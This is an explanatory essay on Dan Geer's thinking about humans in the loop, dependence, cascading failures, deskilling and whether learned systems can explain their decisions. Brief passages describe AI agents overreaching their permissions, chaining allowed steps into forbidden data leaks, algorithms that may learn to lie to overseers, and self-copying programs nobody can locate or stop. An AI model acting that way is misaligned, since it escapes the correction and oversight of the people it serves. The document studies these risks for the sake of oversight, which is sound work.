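# Dan Geer on Humans in the Loop, Automation and Loss of Oversight

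## Who Dan Geer is and why he ties risk to dependence

Dan Geer is an American computer security analyst who writes about what happens to a society as it comes to rely on machines it cannot supervise. He often asks whether a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can override, what an automated system does, makes that system safer or gets in its way. He trained in electrical engineering and then in biostatistics. At MIT in the 1980s he worked on the X Window System, which draws windows on the screens of Unix computers, and on Kerberos, a protocol by which computers on a network check who a user is. According to Lawfare's biographical note *Dan Geer*, he started the first information security consulting firm on Wall Street in 1992, was the principal author of "Cyberinsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" in 2003, and has appeared before Congress five times. For many years he was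 chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, the investment firm of the US intelligence community.

Geer's thinking on people and automation is spread over talks, columns and essays. On 8 February 2012, he gave the talk "People in the Loop: Are They a Failsafe or a Liability?" at the Suits and Spooks meeting in Washington. *Application Security Matters* (Geer, 2012), another talk from that year, summarizes its argument. He returned to the question in "Letting Go of the Steering Wheel", a column in the Winter 2017 issue of *;login:*, the magazine of USENIX (2017), an association for computing professionals. *A Rubicon*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, gives the fullest account of the theory of risk behind his thinking. He gave the talk "Hard Choices" in San Francisco on 24 February 2020, at a summit of the Cloud Security Alliance (2019), an industry body.

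Two essays for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, followed in July 2024. *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (McGraw, Geer and Figueroa, 2024) is about the data that companies use to train large language models, and *It Is Time to Act* (Geer, 2024) responds to a worldwide computer outage. Teresa Shea, a former director of signals intelligence at the National Security Agency, interviewed Geer for The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer* between the US election of November 2024 and the inauguration of January 2025. She introduced him as a senior fellow at In-Q-Tel who lives on a small farm in Tennessee, where his only telephone is a landline.

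### From dependence to rare, large failures

Geer starts from the premise that risk comes from dependence. "You're not at risk from something unless you're dependent on it," he told The Cipher Brief. By dependence he means reliance on anything whose failure would cause harm, including peace. Taken that broadly, the premise is close to a definition, and he does not argue for it. In the 2018 essay he wrote that aggregate risk is a monotonically increasing function of aggregate dependence, which means that risk rises whenever dependence does. In 2024 he wrote "proportional", so that doubling the dependence would double the risk. Neither essay supports this stronger claim, and the rest of his theory counts against it, because there the danger depends on how dependences connect as well as how many there are.

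Dependence also passes along chains. A patient depends on a hospital, the hospital on its records system, and the records system on a software supplier the patient has never heard of. Geer calls this interdependence and infers that risk passes along the same chain. The inference is sound if each link depends fully on the next. But a hospital that can work from paper charts for a week depends less on its records system, so the patient is less exposed to the supplier. The rule is therefore a strong tendency, not a law of logic. This exception supports Geer's advice, since he ends up recommending such fallbacks. He adds that benefit, unlike risk, is not transitive, but he gives no reason, and the patient does seem to benefit from a supplier who works well.

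Complexity then hides the chains of dependence. Geer borrows the writer Steven Johnson's definition of a complex system as one whose parts interact in many ways and follow local rules, with no higher instruction governing the whole. Nobody in such a system knows how all the parts depend on one another. Geer thinks the First World War, for example, began as it did because none of the sovereigns understood the interdependencies in their own treaties. He also writes that manual mechanisms almost never share a way of failing, while software mechanisms almost always do. He gives no figures for this, but tells readers who doubt it that it is at least the conservative assumption. He often argues this way, asking which mistake would be worse instead of whether a premise is true. That argument needs an estimate of the drawbacks of caution, which he seldom gives.

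The last step, from hidden links to very large failures, is the one with mathematics behind it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that ten hospitals each lose their records system one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. On an average day 0.1 hospitals are down, and the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. Now suppose that they fail only when a supplier they all share fails, again one day in a hundred. The average is still 0.1, but all ten now go down together three or four times a year, and a manager who studied the log of any single hospital would see no difference. This is what Geer means by heavy tails: extreme events account for far more of the total risk than anyone would guess from ordinary days. He says that *unacknowledged* correlations produce them "by definition", but correlation has this effect whether or not anybody has noticed it, and the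 failure to notice it means that nobody has prepared.

The shared supplier is a case of common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several mechanisms at once because they share a component or design. In a cascade failure, a fault spreads from one part of a connected system to others. Geer counts cascades as one of only two cyber risks that matter at the level of national security. The other is a service that is inherently a single point of failure, such as the root of the Domain Name System, the directory that turns internet names into addresses. He thinks a state can protect such a service with layers of defence if it is willing to pay for them. A cascade is harder to deal with because, like a forest fire, it stops only at breaks made beforehand.

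### Why spare copies do not stop an attacker

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, a spare that takes over. Suppose one of the hospitals keeps its records on two identical servers. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of burning out on a given day, and the burnouts are unrelated, the hospital loses both one day in ten thousand. But if an attacker finds a flaw in the server software, the same attack works on both machines because both contain the flaw. Paper charts would survive, and so might a second records system that other people had built from different software. Geer asks for this "diversity of mechanism" wherever the opponent is "sentient", by which he means having the judgement and attention of a capable person.

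Geer writes that redundancy even adds to risk against such an opponent. Whether it does depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to put the hospital out of action has to break both servers, so the second server leaves the hospital no worse off. But an attacker who wants to steal the records needs to break into only one, and the second server gives him another place to try. Attackers also already know the code that everybody reuses, and Geer cites work by Sandy Clark and colleagues, who found that familiarity with a body of code helps predict how quickly people will discover vulnerabilities in it.

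When the essay came out, a reader of the security blog Schneier on Security (2018) objected that redundancy can make a deliberate attacker's job exceptionally hard, citing voting protocols. In such a protocol, several machines do the same computation and the majority answer is accepted, so an intruder has to corrupt most of them. The objection holds if the intruder has to break into each machine separately, for instance because different people hold the keys, but not if one flaw lets the intruder into all of them.

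The outage of 19 July 2024 complicates Geer's rule that redundancy protects against accidents. CrowdStrike, a security company, released a faulty software update. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives two months later, the chair described disrupted medical systems in hospitals, thousands of flights grounded or cancelled around the world, and banks out of service. No attacker was involved, yet a hospital with two servers that both took the update could lose both. Redundancy's protection therefore depends on whether a single cause can reach every copy. Attackers look for such causes, but they can also arise by accident, as this one did. Geer came closer to this view a week after the outage, when he wrote that "a jillion devices all alike offers no protection at all".

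Diversity has drawbacks, since every extra mechanism needs people to maintain it and brings its own flaws. The security engineer Marcus Ranum, whom Geer quoted in 2012, wanted the opposite: the whole planet on "a small common set of codebases", with software delivered as a service. Geer disagreed with nearly all of it but granted that it was coherent. He himself cites a finding that helps Ranum's case. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter showed that stable code under stable oversight can shed its vulnerabilities over time, and a few codebases are easier to keep stable than many. Ranum's arrangement might well fail less often, but Geer told The Cipher Brief that prudent people should plan for the greatest damage rather than the most probable.

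Geer argues that markets favour the single efficient mechanism until the alternatives disappear. McGraw and colleagues see the same narrowing in AI, where most users build on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models trained by even fewer companies.

### How quiet turns into more dependence

Geer thinks the danger grows if nothing is done, partly because of good security work. Engineers fix the faults they know about, so failures come less often. The longer people go without a failure, the more they assume that they are safe, and the more they hand over to the system. Geer calls this a positive feedback loop. He has compared it to a forest in which no small fires burn, so that fuel builds up for a very large one. The Internet Society's *Dan Geer Revisits 2014 BlackHat Recommendations* (2016) describes the fuel on the Internet as "unwarranted trust and dependence". Geer's historical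 example is the potato in Ireland, which helped to double the population in sixty years. When the famine began, most of the Irish were living on potatoes and milk alone.

Geer writes that nobody can estimate society's total dependence on digital systems, and that people will therefore underestimate it. But people can also overestimate what they cannot measure, so the loop depends on a further assumption, that people judge their reliance on a thing by how often it has failed them. This is plausible, but Geer does not argue for it separately.

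Geer comes closest to offering data in the 2012 talk. He had worked out how long each major computer virus outbreak took to double the number of infected machines, and plotted the doubling times by date. Outbreaks became rarer while the doubling times fell along a hyperbolic curve. He read this as co-evolution, in which only faster strains get through as defences improve. He concluded that by the time a truly virulent strain appeared, dependence would be so complete "as to guarantee collapse". The plot supports half of the loop, the longer calm between faster outbreaks. But it doesn't measure trust or reliance, so it cannot show that the calm makes people depend on the system more, and "guarantee" goes well beyond the evidence.

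Geer's best-documented example is the airline cockpit. He quotes the journalist William Langewiesche, who wrote about the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 and described a spiral in which poor human performance leads to automation, which makes human performance worse, which leads to more automation. That spiral is driven by lost skill, whereas Geer's loop is driven by misplaced confidence. Each can worsen the other, but evidence for one does not by itself support the other. Aviation also has a safeguard that the loop leaves out. Airlines no longer want to hide equipment failures from one another, as Geer remarked to The Cipher Brief, so they can learn from a small failure at one company even in a year with few accidents.

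### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament for automatic programs. According to Cyber Defense Magazine, seven machines played capture-the-flag, a game in which each side attacks its rivals' software while defending its own.

Geer sees the history of computer security much as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould saw evolution, as long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. In the 2017 column for USENIX he counted three bursts. The first began when Microsoft put internet networking software into Windows 95, which connected a system designed for a single owner to strangers, some of them malicious. The second came around 2006, when attackers who bragged publicly about what they found were displaced by professionals who kept it secret and used it. The third was the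 Cyber Grand Challenge, which showed him that work that had needed human experts would "shortly come within the ken of fully automatic programs".

Geer had half expected it. In his 2012 talk, he listed the death of the general-purpose computer third and the complete handover of protection to machines as a possible fourth. Five years later, he had dropped the general-purpose computer from the list and moved the handover up. One tournament is thin evidence for a turning point in history, but later events supported his view. By the time he spoke to The Cipher Brief, machine-learning tools had found a vulnerability that people had missed, and he called the discovery "a marker in time".

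The tournament did not settle who would gain. Mike Walker, who ran it for DARPA, said the next day that all security tools are dual-use, and a program that can find a flaw to repair it can also find it to exploit it. If attackers have such programs, a defence may lose while it waits for a person's approval. Geer had taken that side in 2012, when he wrote that in a world of constant connection the human practitioner is "largely a liability, not a failsafe". But defensive software that learns from data is one more thing to depend on, and so by his own premise one more source of risk, especially if nobody can find out why it acts as it does. In his 2017 USENIX column, Geer raised the question again, this time without a ready answer: "is keeping a human in the loop a liability or a failsafe?"

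## When a person in the loop is a safeguard and when a liability

In a single column, Geer gives reasons why people cannot keep up with the systems they oversee, but insists that the gravest decisions still need a person. He also offers a rule for telling the two situations apart.

### Reaction time, scale and bandwidth

In his 2017 column for USENIX, Geer briefly mentions the danger that a defence will lose while it waits for approval, but he spends longer on the number of devices. He estimated that the stock of networked devices was growing by 35 percent a year, which is a twentyfold increase in a decade. He also cited a forecast of 45 trillion networked sensors by 2035, more than five thousand for each person alive. Nobody can watch that many, so their owners will leave them "free-running", operating without supervision after deployment. The forecast may be far too high, but the argument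 holds for much lower numbers, since hardly anyone could watch even a hundred sensors.

Remote operators also see only what the network can carry to them. Geer's example is the F-35 fighter. Lieutenant Colonel Rhett Hierlmeier, who ran its training centre, told *Popular Science* that pilots would one day fight from inside what was then a simulator. Asked what that would take, he answered "Bandwidth." Engineers were therefore working on aircraft that could make more decisions on board and transmit less data. Geer expects the same in computer security, because the number of devices is growing faster than the capacity to carry their data. But putting a person where the data are also gets around limited bandwidth. Geer thought it "safe to predict" that the F-35 would be the last manned fighter, yet in 2025 the United States ordered another, the F-47.

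A person in the loop may also be a liability if a machine would be more accurate. In a 2015 USENIX column, Geer wrote that machines were coming that "make fewer mistakes than you" and would put up with any drudgery. He added that everything he saw in the security literature supported automating the work. By 2017 he was asking how the law should protect the operators who remained if someone could show that an algorithm would have made less costly mistakes than they did.

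### What the person has to understand

Geer also holds that the more important a decision is, the more vital it is to keep a human in the loop. For that person's presence to mean something, he says, people should work with data they have "some feel for" and of which they have at least a calibrated understanding. In statistics, a person is calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the alarms she calls 90 percent likely to be real are real. Operators can learn this only if they find out whether their past calls were right, and someone who dismisses an alarm often never does.

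Recent work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, gives an idea of how often the condition fails. Many agents ask the user for approval before they act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Because people file such reports when something goes wrong, the reports can't be used to measure how often a prompt prevented harm.

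*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people reviewing an agent's actions approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that the prompts showed them, or 40 percent, and stopped the other 60 percent or so. The analysis was exploratory, and because each person judged several actions, the figure is less certain than one based on 238 separate judgements. In an early sample of 94 participants, those who wrote rules for the agent in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed its actions, so even an inattentive reviewer can be a better safeguard than a rule written beforehand.

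Some harm is not visible in any single approval prompt. An agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send email, and the user may sensibly approve each step without noticing that together they send the list to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes prompts that restate what the user wanted and spell out the combined consequence of the steps. Such prompts would put Geer's condition into practice, since the user would be judging an outcome she understands rather than an obscure command.

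### The rule of available sentience

Geer divides the cases by whether sentience is available, meaning a capable person's judgement and attention. He writes that "when sentience is available, automation will increase risk". When it is not available, he says automation can reduce risk but won't necessarily do so.

Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises a million alerts a day, and its twenty analysts can examine 240 each, or 4,800 in total. If they choose at random, they have about a one-in-two-hundred chance of opening the alert that marks a real break-in. A program that ranks the alerts, and puts the real one in the top 4,800 only half the time, raises that chance to one in two. The program replaces nobody, because nobody was reading the other 995,200 alerts. If the bank then dismisses fifteen analysts because the program is cheaper, the program does replace available sentience, and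 by Geer's rule the bank's risk goes up. He thinks this is what usually happens, since people tend to automate as soon as a machine costs less than labour.

Shutting down a power grid, by contrast, is a rare decision, a restart can take days, and trained operators are on duty at all hours. Software that could shut down the grid on its own would give a fault or an intruder a new way to black out a region. But the grid also has protective relays that disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second, which no operator could do in time. "Available" therefore has to mean available within the time the decision allows, though Geer does not say this.

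Geer also does not say how to measure whether there is enough capable attention for a task. Randall Degges of the software security company Snyk described one method in IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). A company logs every decision its AI makes, has a person check whether they would have decided the same way, and removes the person as agreement approaches 100 percent. This is better than guessing, but it measures agreement rather than correctness, so a machine scores lower when it is right and the reviewer is wrong. The score also averages over mostly routine decisions, while in Geer's theory of risk the rare decision is the one that matters. If one decision in ten thousand can ruin the company, a machine that gets only that one wrong still scores 99.99 percent.

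The rule is least convincing where the machine is more accurate than the person. A pharmacist can calculate a dose by hand, but a computer makes fewer mistakes, and it is hard to believe that using one increases risk. Geer could answer that fewer errors do not always mean less risk. Suppose a thousand doctors each misread one scan in twenty, but miss different things. A program that misreads one in fifty is more accurate, but if all thousand rely on it, they will all miss the same kind of tumour until somebody notices. This answer supports the rule as a warning about large shared failures, but "will increase risk" is too strong as a claim about everyday accuracy.

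### Whether people lose the skill to take over

A person who is available to take over from a machine may no longer be capable of it after ten years of watching. In the 2018 essay, Geer quotes Langewiesche on this cockpit spiral, in which automation reduces pilots' workload when it is already low and increases it when it is high. An autopilot flies the quiet hours over the ocean, and when something breaks it hands over to pilots who have had little practice and must first work out what is happening. Geer expects the same of self-driving cars. He also cites Nadine Sarter of the University of Michigan, who said the loss of skill is particularly acute among senior long-haul pilots.

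Langewiesche's account concerns the crash of Air France flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. French investigators concluded that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognized the stall, although a warning sounded. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

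The crash shows that automation can hand over control at the worst moment and that a trained crew can then fail at a basic task. We can't tell from it whether these pilots had once been better at that task, or whether more flying by hand would have saved them. Langewiesche also blames modern jets for letting people into the cockpit who probably never had the skills. Nor can we tell from one crash how many others autopilots have prevented. To answer those questions, we would have to compare the same people before and after they start to use a machine.

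Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, made such a comparison at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how 19 very experienced doctors did without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

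Something other than the software may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, whose comments Science Media Centre Spain (2025) published, thought the heavier workload might explain the result. That would fit the study's finding that, even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

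Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software, and counted how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
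|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, and neither group did significantly worse once it was gone. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and the improvement doctors make during training could hide such a decline.

The two results may both be right. The researchers measured the Polish doctors while they were still using the software on other days, but measured the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once the software is gone. It would then be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, which is also easier to believe of doctors who averaged 27 years' experience and had used the software for three months. This is only partly reassuring, because people are still relying on a machine when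 it fails in daily use. The evidence is also thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cites only the Polish study as direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI. Geer's spiral is a reasonable worry, but hardly anyone has measured it outside aviation.

### Who is to blame

Geer asked about an operator who errs where an algorithm would not have. Courts have already dealt with the opposite case, in which the algorithm erred and the operator did not correct it in time. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) recount the official findings in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2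 seconds before the impact, about the minimum time a person needs to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, after 19 minutes without having to intervene. Chiodo and colleagues write that criminal and civil liability fell on her and not on the company.

The two cases together mean that operators risk blame both for overruling a machine that was right and for trusting one that was wrong. If courts come to treat the algorithm's answer as the standard of care, operators will be safest approving everything, and the person Geer wanted as a safeguard will no longer provide a real check on the machine.

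Chiodo and colleagues connect blame to the design of the system. They model the machine as a program that sometimes stops to ask a person for input, and count the requests whose answers can change the result. There are none if the person can only stop the machine, as in the Uber car, one if the person makes a single choice at the end, and any number if person and machine pass the work back and forth. A route planner could present a single route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey by asking the driver a series of questions. The questions also make the driver's task manageable, since twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one route from more than a million.

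Each question the machine asks a person reveals something about what it is doing, so a system that asks often is easier to explain. But it is also harder to say whose contribution caused a bad result. If the person only makes a single choice at the end, responsibility is clear but the machine's reasoning is hidden. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which may go too far. Their model assumes a deterministic machine, one that always does the same thing with the same input, so an investigator could rerun it with one of the person's answers changed and see whether the harm still occurs. But a changed answer can lead to new questions that nobody answered at the time.

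For cases where nobody can trace the cause, they point to British court rulings on workers who had inhaled asbestos under several employers. The judges divided liability according to how much exposure each employer was responsible for. If courts applied the same rule to Geer's question, the company that designed the system would pay for its share of the risk, even where the operator made the last mistake.

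Lawmakers could also prevent some of these disputes by deciding beforehand what the person in the loop is supposed to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, write that regulators often insert people "sloppily", setting up both the person and the system to fail. For example, someone meant to catch errors needs time and information, and someone meant to answer for the decision needs the authority to refuse it.

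### The 2026 dispute over cyber defence

In March 2026, at the RSAC security conference, several executives argued that defence can no longer wait for people. Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, called human review "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning one that AI agents carry out. According to IT Brew, Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, said a human in the loop was no long-term solution for large operations. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said his company had already dropped human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases". Google Cloud sells automated security, and Vodafone and PayPal would save on staff by using it.

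Their premise is still sound. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker kept by security researchers, which measures the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Geer told The Cipher Brief in his interview that attackers still have a structural advantage.

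By his rule, the executives are right wherever no capable person could act in time. No person could cut off an infected laptop within a second, as software can, and a technician can reconnect the laptop if the software was wrong. But the need for speed does not justify automating decisions that can wait ten minutes for someone who understands them, such as whether to suspend a bank's payments. An attacker might even fake an intrusion so that the bank automatically shuts itself down. If thousands of companies buy the same defensive product, they all depend on it at once, as CrowdStrike's customers did in July 2024.

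The opinion piece raises a harder problem for Geer. It argues that reviewers either redo the machine's work, which leaves little point in having the machine, or don't, which leaves little point in having reviewers. This is too simple, because checking work is often much easier than doing it. An engineer who could not have found a flaw may still be able to test whether the repair works. But where checking is as hard as the work itself, the reviewer adds delay without adding safety. For those cases, the piece recommends slowing the system down or narrowing its task until people can review it, or else admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the controls accordingly. Geer similarly requires that the person understand the data, and a bank that keeps someone in the loop only for form's sake does not meet that condition.

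## Systems that cannot say why they acted

Geer wants the people in the loop to understand what they are looking at, which is hard if the machine cannot explain its actions. He calls this missing property "interrogatability", meaning that someone can ask a system why it made a decision and get a useful answer. In his 2017 column for USENIX, he called preserving it the "pinnacle research-grade problem" in computer security and described how systems lose it.

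### How useful automation becomes opaque

Geer writes that the more people value a piece of automation, the more data they give it. Computing power never keeps up with the data, so they come to prefer algorithms that use data efficiently. The more efficient an algorithm is, the harder it is to know what it is doing. Beyond some level of dependence on such an algorithm, "there can be no going back".

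A bank's fraud filter might start as ten rules that any clerk can read. It works, so the bank feeds it every transaction, then replaces the rules with a learned model because ten rules cannot make use of so much data. Five years later, the filter blocks a customer's card, nobody can say why, and the clerks who once checked payments by hand have left.

The early steps describe today's language models well. McGraw and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the leading models needed trillions to tens of trillions of data points and that building one from scratch cost about $100 million, which is a strong reason to economize. They also cited a forecast that developers would use up the public supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. A shortage of text might slow the growth in data, but it would not help people find out why a model acted as it did.

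The claim that efficiency leads to opacity is weaker. Someone who finds a name in a phone book by repeatedly halving the pages left to search is much faster than someone who reads from the first page, and can explain the method just as well. Language models are opaque mainly because nobody wrote the rules they follow. McGraw and colleagues write that programmers turn to machine learning when they can supply many examples of what they want, such as pictures of tigers, but cannot say how to recognize one. An inefficient learned model would be just as hard to explain as an efficient one. But efficiency would add to the problem if it forced each part of a network to do several unrelated jobs at once, which is how many researchers have explained the opacity of neural networks.

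Geer does not say how much dependence is too much. A year later, in *A Rubicon*, he wrote more cautiously that going back would be "costly, if even possible". A government can force a company to withdraw a new model. In *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (Tews, 2026), the policy consultant Evan Swarztrauber recounts how US export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable model worldwide in June 2026, three days after its release. The government reversed its decision eighteen days later. Hardly anyone can have come to depend on the model in three days, so a better test of Geer's claim would be a company that had to give up all such models after years of using them.

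### Control without causes

Geer distinguishes between models that explain causes and models that control outcomes. Newton wanted to explain causes, and he needed only force, mass and acceleration. A government that wants to steer its economy can use a model with thousands of inputs, many of them nearly identical, because it needs good forecasts more than an explanation. Security companies mostly sell models for control. Their anomaly detectors flag anything outside the usual range, regardless of the cause.

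A made-up example shows why the numbers inside a control model can be meaningless. A company wants to predict how many hours its technicians will need to clean up after an infection. Each infected laptop takes two hours, and sets off one alert from the antivirus program and one from the network monitor. In the company's records, the number of antivirus alerts, *a*, therefore always equals the number of network alerts, *b*. Any formula of the form *wa* + (2 − *w*)*b* fits those records perfectly, whatever the value of *w*. Here are four of them, applied to ten infected laptops:

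| Formula | Both alarms work (*a* = 10, *b* = 10) | Antivirus disabled (*a* = 0, *b* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2*a* | 20 hours | 0 hours |
| 2*b* | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| *a* + *b* | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 5*a* − 3*b* | 20 hours | −30 hours |

Anyone who took the coefficients in the last formula literally would conclude that network alerts save the technicians work. On ordinary days this doesn't matter, because all four formulas give the same answer. But when an intruder disables the antivirus program, they give different answers, and the company can't tell from its records which one to believe.

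McGraw and colleagues say that such coefficients "have an effect but have no meaning", and that this confounds the search for explanations of generative AI. They are right about each coefficient on its own, but the two coefficients in every formula add up to 2, the true number of hours per laptop, so a combination of parameters can mean something when no single one does. A short formula also may not be causal. The only input to the formula 2*a* is antivirus alerts, but infections, not alerts, create work for technicians.

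Neural networks that classify images also rely on patterns that people would not recognize as reasons. In his column, Geer quotes a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to see could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the picture. If a company used the second network to check the first, both might therefore fail together, which is the common-mode failure Geer fears.

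Geer places himself "in the control camp, not the causality camp", but he also demands to be able to ask an algorithm "Why did you do that?" and get a meaningful answer. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because asking why a model gave an output is different from asking what causes something in the world. If someone asks why the formula *a* + *b* predicted 20 hours, the complete answer is that there were ten alerts of each kind, even though alerts do not cause the work. For a model with a trillion parameters, the complete answer would be a correct calculation, but one too long to be useful to anyone. Geer admits that getting both control and interrogatability is difficult.

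### The rule in *A Rubicon*

In the 2018 essay Geer turned this demand into a rule that people must never trust an algorithm derived from machine learning unless they can usefully examine its reasons on demand. He says they must secure that ability before they depend on the algorithm. His example is the question "Why did my self-driving car kill me?" The answer might be that there were fifteen people on the sidewalk. The passenger's family might think that a terrible reason, but they could dispute it in court. Geer thinks human self-determination requires that such questions have an answer.

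People do rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Geer admires clinical trials, which can show that a drug is safe and effective without showing why. But a drug does not change after its trial, and no opponent is trying to make it fail. A learned security system may keep changing and may face such opponents, so the rule is most convincing there. "Never" goes too far where people can check the result directly. If an AI model reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can confirm it by making the program crash, without knowing how the model found it.

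Geer also considers an algorithm autonomous if it is uninterrogatable, uncorrectable or unlocatable. The operator of an uninterrogatable trading program can switch it off but may not know when to. A satellite with a broken receiver is uncorrectable, even if its engineers understand every line of its software. A program that has copied itself onto unknown computers is unlocatable, so nobody can be sure they have stopped it. Geer expects these properties to reinforce one another. His use of "autonomous" is broad enough to include the satellite even if its software only keeps the batteries warm. In all three cases, people have lost some of the means of control.

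Geer adds that it is "conservative to assume that algorithms will learn to lie to us". If they do, somebody must be able to check the reasons a system gives against what happened inside it.

Geer worries more about systems that change without supervision. In 2017 he wrote that if any free-running devices modify themselves, "the concept of attack surface is just plain over". An attack surface is the set of places where an intruder can try to get in, and a list of those places is of little use if the software keeps changing. In his 2020 talk "Hard Choices" he asked whether people should let self-modifying systems run free at all.

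Today's language models only partly fit this description. Their parameters usually stay fixed after training until the developer releases a new version. But a company that builds on someone else's model may find that the new version behaves differently and is just as opaque as the old one. McGraw and colleagues compare this to programming against an undocumented and unstable interface.

Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, took the worry further. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, was working at OpenAI by then. They wrote that people would soon have to ask why an AI system considers something a bug, as well as why it fixed it, and they called the reasoning behind such decisions "fundamentally inaccessible". Elsewhere in the essay they make the weaker, more defensible claim that people cannot *yet* fully interpret these models. Ordinary software is often poorly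 understood too. Cedarbaum, Serena and colleagues (2026), in *How Our Growing Software Dependence Threatens National Security*, discuss a "software understanding gap" between the pace at which people produce software and their ability to understand it.

### From source code to source data

When a conventional program misbehaves, engineers can read its source code. Careful companies also keep the tools they used to build each version, so they can rebuild an old one and find out when a flaw was introduced. McGraw and colleagues call this forensic readiness and argue that machine learning needs the same for data: "What matters more is not source code but source data." An engineer who reads the code that trains a language model learns how the training works but very little about what the model will do.

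At the end of his interview with The Cipher Brief, Geer promised an essay in early 2025 on the implications of this change. In the June 2025 essay, he and Aitel suggested keeping records of the models, prompts and datasets used to produce AI-written software. *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (Atlantic Council, 2025) similarly urges organizations to "Know Your Supplier" and to consider all the data an AI system uses, not just its training data.

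Such records would help an investigator find out, for example, whether someone had planted false documents in the training data. But while an engineer can follow source code line by line to see what a program will do with a given input, nobody can work out what a model will do by reading a trillion words of training text. The result also depends on how developers train the model. Geer wrote in 2017 that what algorithms learn "depends on how their learning is scored". McGraw and colleagues praise the OLMo project for releasing its data and tools along with its models. Outsiders can therefore repeat the training, but they still have to work out why the finished model gives a particular answer.

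### Randomness, debugging and testing

Geer told The Cipher Brief that generative AI is "stochastic all the way down", meaning that chance affects everything it produces. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives "approve" 60 percent and "refuse" 40 percent, the same loan application can be approved on one run and refused on the next. Geer said that turning off the randomness would remove much of what makes these systems valuable, but that the randomness conflicts with debugging, in which a programmer repeats the input that caused a failure until the cause is clear.

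Some of the randomness isn't deliberate. The output can vary even if the software always takes the most probable word. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025), Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues trace this to the way computers round numbers. On a typical computer, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 to 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. A large model runs on many processors at once, and the order in which they finish can change such sums. If two words are almost equally probable, the difference may determine which one the software picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the model somewhat. Here Geer's link between efficiency and opacity does hold, because the faster arrangement produces output that is harder to reproduce.

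Repeatable output would not be enough to make a language model trustworthy. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security firm Trail of Bits (2025), compares language models with compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. It argues that compilers are deterministic and also guarantee that the translation preserves the meaning of the source code. A language model with no randomness could still give the same wrong answer every time.

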